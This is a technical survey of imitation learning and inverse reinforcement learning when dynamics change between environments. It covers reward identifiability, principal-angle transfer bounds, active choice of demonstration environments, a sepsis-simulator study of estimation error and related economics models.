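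They report better results than earlier offline methods under changed dynamics, but the method can only reweight steps that appear in the demonstrations, so it provides no guidance in new states. A perfect copy of the expert also has zero loss under any dynamics, so the method would still favour the expert's old actions even if the controls were reversed.

In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) apply the same idea to a model that has already learned many behaviours from exploratory data in the source environment. Their method selects the behaviour that best fits the demonstrations in the worst case. This was far faster than training a robust policy for each task and more robust than the standard way of choosing a behaviour.

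The best experimental results come from methods that give partial reward for behaviour close to the expert's. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that encodes whole trajectories with a diffusion model and uses the encoding to reward the learner for behaving similarly to the expert. The researchers tested it on a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant, using demonstrations from a cheetah with half the usual torso length and an ant with two disabled legs. The method came close to the expert's performance on both tasks. SMODICE, an occupancy-matching method, levelled off well below the expert on the cheetah, and a related method failed on both tasks.

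In the original ant test the learner was disabled, but here the expert is, so a learner that only matches the expert may perform worse than its own body allows. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also reports better results than SMODICE on the same cheetah task, using a different learned distance between states.

Demonstrations may help little when their source environment is very different from the target. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method that combines source demonstrations with evidence from the target, and tests it on changes such as doubled gravity and friction cut to a tenth. When the two environments differed greatly, the method generally did better with more weight on the target evidence.

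The strongest theoretical guarantee, from *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), is for a learner that is allowed to stop, and it holds however the dynamics change. The learner has demonstrations with actions from the source environment and state-only recordings of the expert in the target. It considers all the policies in a given class that agree with the source demonstrations, follows one, and stops as soon as any of a small set of the others would act differently. The target recordings determine which policies are in that set.

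For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the source and that its expected cost in the target until it stops is close to the expert's. Neither guarantee depends on the length of the task, except through the largest possible total cost. But for a class of a million policies, their formula requires about 8.4 million recordings from each environment to keep the stopping rate below 5% and the extra cost below 5% of the largest possible cost, with 95% confidence.

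The main theorem allows any change in the effects of actions but assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. An expert that adapted to the change, for example by pressing left instead of right once the controls were reversed, would violate this assumption. An extension allows the expert's policy to differ, with guarantees that weaken as the difference grows. The theorem also does not limit how often the learner stops in the target environment, so a learner that stopped there at the first step would satisfy the guarantee without doing any of the task.

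## Rewards learned from demonstrations in several environments

Goel and colleagues' learner used recordings from a second environment to decide when to stop. A learner that recovers a reward can instead use a second environment to learn more about the expert's reward. In the original corridor, an expert that keeps pressing right may be rewarded for pressing right or for being in C. If the controls change and the expert adapts, its new choices distinguish these two possibilities.

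### What a second environment reveals

Demonstrations in a single environment do not determine the state values V of a soft-optimal expert. With n states and k actions, the expert's policy supplies only n(k − 1) of the nk independent numbers needed to fix the reward (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

Any change to the reward is a direction in a space with nk dimensions. Potential shaping can change the reward along n independent directions without changing the expert's behaviour. The directions at right angles to all of these make up the *identifiable subspace*, the part of the reward that demonstrations can reveal. Shaping depends on the dynamics, so a second environment usually has different undetermined directions. A learner that observes the expert in both environments still cannot determine the reward along directions that are undetermined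 in both. There is always at least one such direction, because adding the same constant to every reward never affects behaviour.

The expert has the same reward in both environments, so the formula for a soft-optimal expert's feasible rewards must give the same result in each:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a)V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a)V₂(s′)

The learner knows the policies, dynamics and discount factors, so the only unknowns are the 2n entries of V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues prove that two "value-distinguishing" environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates that the reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

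Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, check this condition by writing out the equation for every state-action pair and computing the rank of the matrix that multiplies V₁ and V₂. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank was 2n − 1 for all 100 random pairs of environments they tried, with 18 states and 5 actions, and for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often moves did not go as intended.

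The original and reversed corridors also pass, with nine equations in six unknowns and a rank of 5. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, and earns 1 per step in C. The reward λ log π_E(a|s), which is higher for actions the expert is more likely to take, explains its behaviour in the original corridor as well as the reward for being in C does. The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the controls are reversed.

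| Action in A | Original corridor, either reward | Reversed, reward for being in C | Reversed, reward for the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.8% | 22.1% | 55.8% |
| Stay | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Left | 22.1% | 55.8% | 22.1% |

If the learner observes the first two columns, it can calculate the reward. "Stay" has the same effect in both corridors and the expert chooses it equally often, so A has the same value in both. The same comparison works in B and C. Pressing right in A leads to B in the original corridor and into the wall in the reversed one. The change in its frequency therefore shows how much more the expert values B than A:

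0.25 × log(0.558/0.221) = 0.23 = γ[V(B) − V(A)]

B is worth 0.46 more than A, and the frequency of left in C shows that C is worth 1.15 more than B. With these values, the formula determines the reward up to an added constant, and the reward is exactly 1 higher in C than elsewhere, whatever the action.

This calculation assumes that the expert has fully adapted to the reversed controls. An expert that kept pressing right out of habit would produce the third column, and the learner would infer that the expert preferred pressing right.

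### Other ways to narrow the feasible set

Changing the expert's discount factor can serve the same purpose as changing the dynamics. An impatient expert gives less weight to where an action leads, so comparing it with a patient one separates immediate rewards from later ones. Rolland and colleagues prove that experts with two different discount factors determine the reward in an environment exactly when one expert would determine a state-only reward there. The corridor meets this condition, but the ring of ten cells without a "stay" action does not.

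A fixed end to the task can also help determine the reward. Near the end, fewer future rewards remain, so the expert's choices depend more on the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the task's length and final reward are known, demonstrations in a single environment can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the agent must be able to reach every state at a common step and sufficiently vary how it divides its time among the states.

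Some parts of a reward cannot be learned from demonstrations, however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes do not depend on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. A sailor may prefer sunny days but cannot choose the weather, so this preference never affects the sailor's decisions. It does not affect the best policy in another environment either, as long as the weather stays outside the sailor's control.

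A learner can therefore succeed in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, every reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of feasible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid with 100 cells and four wind directions, where the agent's actions do not affect the wind. After four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, additional experts gave no new information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong in places, but it produced the optimal policy under an unseen distribution of winds.

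Their other example is a model of a firm that invests to maximise profits while its productivity varies randomly. The matrix had a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to determine the reward. Even so, rewards learned at two low levels of volatility transferred to a level at least 15 times as high. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

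### How different the environments need to be

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy it and still be too alike to recover the reward accurately. Cao and colleagues noted that the equations therefore also need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies do not become large errors in the reward.

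*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1 and the true reward is 1 in state 1. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the expert's choices make no difference and the expert acts at random. In the second, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 does so with probability 0.25 + β.

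The rank condition holds for any positive β. However, the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly and, if β is small, fits the second almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, an expert in state 0 chooses the special action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% of the time under the opposite one. The learner would have to observe about 50,000 choices in that state for this difference to reach two standard errors.

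The mistake matters in a third environment, where state 0 is a trap and one of the actions in state 1 leads into it. In state 1, the expert avoids the trap 96% of the time, while a learner with the opposite reward avoids it only 21% of the time. If the two starting states are equally likely, the learner loses 1.24 out of a best possible 8.68, including the bonus for randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the loss as 4.81, but that is how much the expert's policy loses under the opposite reward. Their formula for the third environment also appears to contain a misprint, and the dynamics described here are those that reproduce their figures.

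They propose measuring the difference between two environments with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any undetermined direction of one environment and any undetermined direction of the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because both environments leave the added constant undetermined. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger angle means the condition holds by a wider margin.

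Suppose each expert's suboptimality under the recovered reward is at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learner's loss in any environment is then at most

ε̂ / [c sin²(θ₂/2)]

where θ₂ is the second principal angle between the experts' environments. The constant c depends on the size of the problem, the rewards and the bonus for randomness. For the original and reversed corridors, θ₂ is 37°, so the angle multiplies the error by 10. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, θ₂ is 0.37° and the multiplier is almost 100,000.

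The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss, because c can be extremely small. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of the factors in the bound is 5¹², or about 244 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and that the theorem covers the worst case.

A second theorem shows that a learner with demonstrations from one environment has a small loss in a new environment if the reward fits the expert well and the *largest* principal angle between the two environments is small. This angle can be zero even when the dynamics look very different. For instance, an environment where every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 has the same undetermined directions as one where that probability is 0.25. The largest angle between the two corridors is 55°, which is consistent with the earlier failure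 of a shaped reward when the controls were reversed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a 6 × 6 grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The wind pushed the agent an extra cell with a probability between 1% and 100%. A stronger wind increased the second principal angle between the experts' environments. The learner then had to act in a south wind, or in still air with the four controls swapped round. In both cases, its loss fell as this angle grew, and the effect was larger with the swapped controls. The learner received 1,000 to 1 million demonstrations per expert, each 100 steps long, and the researchers describe the amount of data needed as high.

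### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to obtain and environments are easy to alter, the learner can choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses the example of a maze with three goals and some lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze would never reveal the other two, but changing the walls makes the expert go to a different one.

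Their method keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. The expert then demonstrates in the environment where this lowest loss is greatest. If this lowest loss is zero in every available environment, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Victor Villin and five co-authors, replaces the expected loss with a measure of information and adds guarantees. It assumes a soft-optimal expert, demonstrations of fixed length, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner chooses dynamics from a finite set, and the goal is a reward that minimises the greatest loss across that set.

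The information that dynamics P provide about a direction v depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour under P responds to changes in the reward along v. Formally, I_P(v) is the second derivative of the best achievable return, including the bonus, as the reward moves along v. It is zero if such a change never affects behaviour, for instance because it concerns only states that the agent cannot reach. After k rounds under dynamics P₁ to P_k, the *information gain* of P is

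g(P) = max over v of I_P(v) / [I_{P₁}(v) + … + I_{P_k}(v)]

The maximum is over the directions that some of the available dynamics help to determine. The gain is high if behaviour under P depends on a part of the reward the learner still knows little about. The gain also bounds the learner's loss under P, so the current reward may do worst under the dynamics with the highest gain.

Villin and colleagues use the following algorithm:

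1. Watch the expert under each of the available dynamics in turn until the reward estimate is reliable (the warm-up).
2. Use the estimate to calculate the information gain of each of the available dynamics.
3. Watch the expert under the dynamics with the highest gain.
4. Fit the reward to all demonstrations so far and return to step 2.

They prove that after the warm-up, apart from logarithmic factors, the greatest loss in the set falls in proportion to

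d·d* / N

where N is the total number of demonstrations and d is the number of reward dimensions that the set can determine. The effective dimension d* also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved the same 1/N rate for the squared error of a reward learned under fixed dynamics.

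For dynamics outside the training set, the error has a further term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. This term is proportional to the information that the new dynamics would give about directions that no dynamics in the set can determine. If behaviour in the target depends on one of those directions, the demonstrations do not determine that behaviour, and only a different choice of training dynamics can help. An expert that deviates slightly from the assumed model adds another error that more demonstrations do not remove, proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

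The guarantee is far from practical. With the settings of Villin and colleagues' first experiment, their formulas require a warm-up of more than a billion demonstrations, while the experiment used 100 in total. They acknowledge that the warm-up condition is conservative, and set the length of the warm-up by hand. The theory predicts an advantage over taking the dynamics in turn only if the set contains more dynamics than there are reward dimensions to determine, and their experiments do not meet this condition. The first has 10 dynamics, and a single one can typically determine about 80 dimensions of the reward. The evidence for choosing dynamics by information gain is therefore mainly experimental.

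### Ten random environments

In the first experiment, the environments have 20 states and 5 actions, and each state-action pair has its own randomly drawn reward. The learner chooses among ten training environments with deterministic dynamics and observes 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. Villin and colleagues then measure the learner's greatest loss over 1,000 unseen environments in which actions have random outcomes.

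The experiments used several kinds of training set. In "uniformly diverse" sets, every pair of dynamics was meant to be about equally different. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some dynamics were much more unusual than others. The table gives the greatest loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs, with the standard error.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
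| Chosen by information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL, trained in one environment | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
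| RIME | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

Reward recovery from one environment did worse than cloning on both kinds of set. Planning with the reward λ log π_E(a|s) and the expert's bonus for randomness is equivalent to cloning in any environment, so both methods implicitly assume a value for the undetermined part of the reward, and cloning's assumption worked better here. The way the rewards were drawn may have helped cloning, since much of the expert's preference for an action came from that action's own reward, which stayed the same in the new environments.

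Villin and colleagues attribute the poor result for one environment to the permanent error described above, but some of it may be due to a shortage of data. Because the demonstrations have a fixed length, the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that a single environment could often determine the whole reward up to a constant. However, much of the necessary information comes from the expert's choices near the end of each demonstration.

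The advantage of learning a reward appeared when the learner had demonstrations from several environments. On the uniformly diverse sets, taking the environments in turn reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them by information gain reduced it only slightly more. RIME, which trains a single policy on demonstrations from several environments, came fairly close at 4.91. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, RIME did worse than cloning, and the choice of environments mattered much more: taking them in turn gave a loss 55% higher than choosing by information gain from the start. The information-gain learner concentrated on the dynamics most similar to the rest of the set and on the single most unusual one.

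The paper lists only cloning and RIME as methods that used the same policy in every environment. This implies that GAIL's scores come from new policies, each trained in an unseen environment on the reward from GAIL's discriminator. That reward loses its information about the expert as GAIL's imitation improves. None of the learners in the table, including GAIL, matched the expert's occupancy under the target's dynamics, so how well that would have worked is unknown.

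The names of the sets are also somewhat misleading. The researchers searched for uniformly diverse sets with a second principal angle of 45° between dynamics, but obtained an average of only 0.03 radians, or about 2°. The arbitrarily diverse sets averaged 0.57 radians, or 33°, yet every method did worse on them. The average angle between pairs therefore poorly predicts how well a reward learned from ten environments will transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that their two-expert bound may be loose with more experts.

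Imitation methods performed about as well as reward learning in the earlier result, where rewards transferred perfectly. That result came from another kind of set, in which all ten dynamics left exactly the same directions of the reward undetermined. In such a set, watching the expert in a second environment adds no information about the reward, however different the environment looks.

The best results in the table come from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. On the arbitrarily diverse training sets, using a third of the demonstrations for a warm-up raised the loss by about 15%. The experiments in the table combine the information gains in all directions. Using only the largest gain, as in the formula above, raised the loss on unseen environments from 12.63 to 15.23. A version that chose all the environments before seeing any demonstrations had a loss of 12.64.

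### One hundred mazes

The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, ranging from almost empty to heavily walled. The agent always starts in the same corner. It earns a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells, but the learner does not know where these cells are or how large each reward is. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from all three goals.

Without a warm-up, choosing mazes by information gain reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100, or one per maze. With a warm-up, the learner caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing by information gain also did best with sets of 5 and 20 mazes. These losses are for the training mazes, so the experiment does not test transfer to new ones.

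The learner often chose mazes with no accessible goal. In an open maze like this, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding. One such demonstration can rule out goals in many cells at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method generally selects environments the expert can solve, because an impossible task leaves little room for loss, and they had considered this an advantage. The maze results are evidence against preferring solvable environments as a general rule, at least when the expert is soft-optimal. A person in an impossible maze might search for a way through or give up, and a learner that assumed random wandering could then draw the wrong conclusion.

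Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than choosing them one at a time, although it had worked well on the random environments. In the mazes, all the reward is in three cells. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner does not know which cells these are, so it cannot tell which walls would be most informative.

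## A sepsis simulator and the cost of estimation error

The learner that chose among mazes had access to their dynamics, but a learner with only recorded data must estimate the dynamics as well as the reward. Its errors about the source environment carry over to the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how these errors spread and how to limit them.

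The learner has two datasets of states, actions and next states, without rewards. One comes from a soft-optimal expert acting in the source environment, and the other from some policy, not necessarily a good one, acting in the target. The two environments share a reward but can differ in their dynamics, discount factor and bonus for randomness, which has size 1 in the source and τ in the target.

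### Estimating in sequence or together

Like Kang and colleagues, Hao and colleagues determine the expert's state values by assuming that the learner knows the reward g(s) of an anchor action a₀. The *sequential* approach then has three steps:

1. Estimate the expert's policy π_E and the source dynamics P₁, and solve q₁(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) q₁(s′,a₀).
2. Compute the reward r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,a₀) + g(s).
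3. Treat this reward as correct and solve the target's Bellman equation, q₂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′).

Here q₂ is the target action value, and V₂ is the state value computed from it, including the bonus for randomness. The function q₁ is used to find the reward, and −q₁(s,a₀) is the expert's state value, where a₀ is the anchor action.

The *coupled* approach solves the equations for q₁ and q₂ together. It attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each equation at every state-action pair and looks for a saddle point over the functions and multipliers. The source multipliers then reflect how much the target depends on each part of q₁. With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer.

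### How a source error reaches the target

Suppose the fitted q₁ is too high by Δ(s,a). The recovered reward is then too high by Δ(s,a) − Δ(s,a₀), so an error at the anchor action a₀ affects the reward of every other action in that state. The error in q₂ is roughly the discounted sum of the reward errors along the path of the best target policy. If the reward is too high by 0.1 at every step and γ₂ is 0.975, the action values are too high by 0.1/0.025 = 4.

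Part of Δ comes from errors in the estimated source dynamics. The rest arises because the fitted q₁ does not exactly solve its own equation. The amount by which the right side of that equation exceeds the left is the *residual*:

b(s,a) = −Δ(s,a) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) Δ(s′,a₀)

If we take action a once and the anchor action from then on, the discounted residuals sum to −Δ(s,a), because all the later terms cancel. The residuals therefore contain the information needed to undo the error. When Hao and colleagues eliminate q₁ from the coupled equations, the target equation gains a correction of −Δ(s,a) + Δ(s,a₀), which cancels the error in the reward.

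This calculation uses the true source dynamics. When they are estimated, the correction removes the error due to the residual but leaves the error due to the dynamics. It also removes only the *first-order* effect, which is proportional to the residual, and leaves smaller terms, such as products of two errors. Errors in the estimated target dynamics still affect both approaches. Estimating the expert's policy adds another first-order error, which coupling removes only if the learner adds a further correction.

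Hao and colleagues also bound the total error of both approaches when data are limited. Both bounds shrink with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving them takes 16 times as many records from each environment. Hao and colleagues do not claim that coupling is better in every sample, because the joint problem is larger.

### What the anchor and the data must supply

A wrong anchor causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a soft-optimal expert acts in the original corridor, and the learner assumes that "stay" earns nothing in any cell, although it earns 1 in C. The only reward that fits both the expert and this assumption is 1 for pressing right in B, −1 for pressing left in C and 0 for everything else. With the controls reversed, a planner using that reward goes back and forth between A and B and never reaches C, because it earns 1 each time it presses right in B.

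The guarantees also require the records to cover certain state-action pairs:

- The source data must include the anchor action in the states that the agent would reach by repeating it.
- The source data must include the pairs found in the target data and, for the coupled approach, those that the best target policy would go on to use.
- The target data must include the pairs that the best target policy would use.

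The bounds grow as these pairs become rarer in the data. A soft-optimal expert takes every action occasionally, but perhaps not often enough. For example, if the anchor is "no treatment" and doctors almost always treat very ill patients, the data contain few records of the action against which the learner measures all the others.

### Treating simulated patients

Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). It tracks four clinical variables over 20 steps. At each step the doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes eight possible actions. Hao and colleagues reduced the simulator to 128 states.

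The simulator gives a reward of 1 when all the patient's readings are normal and no treatment is active, −1 when at least two readings are abnormal, and 0 otherwise. The expert is a soft-optimal policy computed for this reward. The anchor is "no treatment", and the learner is given the anchor's expected reward in each state.

The source and target dynamics are similar. On average, 1.5% of the probability moves to different next states, and the figure is at most 2.6% for any state-action pair. Every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. The discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the bonus for randomness falls from 1 to 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4.

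The learner has 25,000 target episodes, recorded under a policy that follows the expert 80% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The number of source episodes ranges from 2,500 to 12,500. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 2,500 source episodes. The errors are mean squared errors, and regret is suboptimality in the target, including the bonus for randomness.

| Target bonus τ | Approach | Action-value error | State-value error | Regret |
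|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Sequential | 5.41 | 83.4 | 0.171 |
| 0.05 | Coupled | 3.17 | 6.7 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | Sequential | 4.06 | 72.8 | 0.0595 |
| 0.2 | Coupled | 1.02 | 6.3 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | Sequential | 1.60 | 22.6 | 0.0554 |
| 0.4 | Coupled | 0.59 | 2.9 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the state-value error by about 90% but regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on the differences between action values in the same state, so an error that raises them all equally does not change the policy. At τ = 0.05, nearly all the state-value error came from wrong values for the actions the learner chose. Differences between the learner's choices and those of the best policy contributed only about 0.016 under either approach.

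The advantage of coupling shrank as the source data grew. The advantage persisted in a test with a larger change in dynamics, which moved an average of 8.8% of the probability.

A third method started from the sequential solution and then learned a joint correction. It did about as well as full coupling in the target, but at τ = 0.05 the error in its recovered reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the sequential approach and 4.8 for full coupling. This larger error came mainly from the anchor. The error in q₁ was only 0.08 when weighted by how often each pair occurred in the source data, but 489 for "no treatment", so the badly estimated pairs must have been very rare. A reward fitted jointly with one target can therefore work well in that target but poorly in a third environment.

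The experiment includes no imitation baseline, such as behavioural cloning or occupancy matching, so it does not show that recovering a reward was worthwhile. Cloning might have done well because the dynamics changed so little. A fair comparison would also need a version of the imitation baseline that always takes the expert's most common action, because the target rewards randomness less than the source does.

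The experiments also lack a comparison with a sequential learner that solves its first equation exactly. With 1,024 state-action pairs, that equation is a small linear system that can be solved directly wherever the data cover the anchor action. An exact solution leaves no residual, so to first order the sequential approach would match the coupled one. Hao and colleagues trained every method by gradient steps, so they measured the benefit of coupling over a sequential learner that solved its first equation only approximately. The case for coupling is stronger in large problems, where an exact solution is impractical.

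### What a simulator can show about treatment

Researchers could not calculate the errors in the table from hospital records. The simulated experiment therefore provides good evidence about how estimation errors spread, but none that the learned treatments would help real patients.

The expert's choices in the simulation depend only on the 128 states, which the learner also observes. A real doctor may act on information missing from the record, and the learner would then wrongly attribute the resulting choices to the doctor's preferences. Oberst and Sontag list this kind of confounding among the main obstacles to judging a treatment policy from past records. Another is that few patients may have received the treatments the new policy recommends.

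The anchor is correct by construction, because Hao and colleagues define the scoring reward with the same "no treatment" values that they give the learner. That reward also averages over the source's next states, whereas a target patient's outcome depends on the target's dynamics. Regret in the table therefore does not measure patients' health, although the difference should be small because the dynamics are so similar.

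Some questions about treatment remain open even when the dynamics are known exactly. Oberst and Sontag consider a treatment with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and an alternative for which they are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A patient received the original treatment and had the second outcome. Under one causal model, the alternative would have given this patient the third outcome, and under another, the fourth. Both models fit all the probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. Oberst and Sontag choose a model by adding an assumption that cannot be tested with data. Hao and colleagues compare only average returns, so their results do not depend on this assumption.

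### The same problem in economics

Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's payoffs so that they can predict behaviour under new conditions. In their usual form, these models are equivalent to the soft-optimal model, with the randomness in people's choices coming from payoffs that the researcher does not see. Economists usually take the sequential approach, in which they estimate the payoffs, change the environment and solve for the new behaviour.

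Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's high tax on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so a 2022 study estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most people better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

Such a prediction is *identified* if every payoff function that fits the data leads to the same predicted behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give conditions for this. Let F(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let J be any fixed reference action. If the payoffs can take any form and only the transitions change, the new behaviour is identified if and only if the matrix

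[I − γF(a)] [I − γF(J)]⁻¹

stays the same for every action a. This is equivalent to requiring that both environments leave the same directions of the reward undetermined. Few changes in dynamics meet this condition.

They also prove a more useful result, in which behaviour under new transitions is identified although the payoffs are not. It requires the following:

- The state has two parts: k, which the agent's actions affect, and w, which changes independently of them.
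- The payoff is θ₀(a,k) + Z(a,w)θ₁(a,k), where Z is a known function and θ₀ and θ₁ are unknown.
- There are at least three values of w, and they vary expected future Z enough to determine θ₁.
- Only the transitions of w change. The actions, states, discount factor and transitions of k stay the same.

The data then determine θ₁ but not θ₀. The prediction is still unique because θ₀ can vary only by potential shaping, with a potential that depends only on k. The transitions of k have not changed, so the shaping terms still cancel.

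Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. The variable k records whether the firm was in the market the year before, and w is demand, which is high, medium or low. The researcher knows the firm's operating profit at each level of demand but not its fixed cost, its entry cost or the scrap value it receives on leaving. To estimate a model, researchers usually assume that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. Both are positive in this example, so either assumption is wrong.

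The last two columns give the predicted probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low. Before any change, it is 73.0%.

| Model | Entry cost | Scrap value | All demand levels equally likely each year | Entry cost cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 9 | 10 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed zero | −0.5 | 0 | 87.0% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 120 | 87.0% | 99.8% |

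All three models predict the same response to the new pattern of demand, even though their estimates of the entry cost range from −0.5 to 113.5. The subsidy changes the undetermined part of the payoffs, so its predicted effect depends on the assumption. One model predicts an effect in the wrong direction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that an earlier study of a similar model changed the transitions of k instead, and its predictions were also in the wrong direction.

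The sepsis experiment changes how patients respond to treatment. This changes k, so the result for w does not apply, and the predicted behaviour depends on the anchor being right.

If no such assumption is credible, researchers can calculate a range of predictions instead. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, derives bounds on outcomes such as average welfare. These bounds narrow as researchers add mild restrictions on the payoffs.
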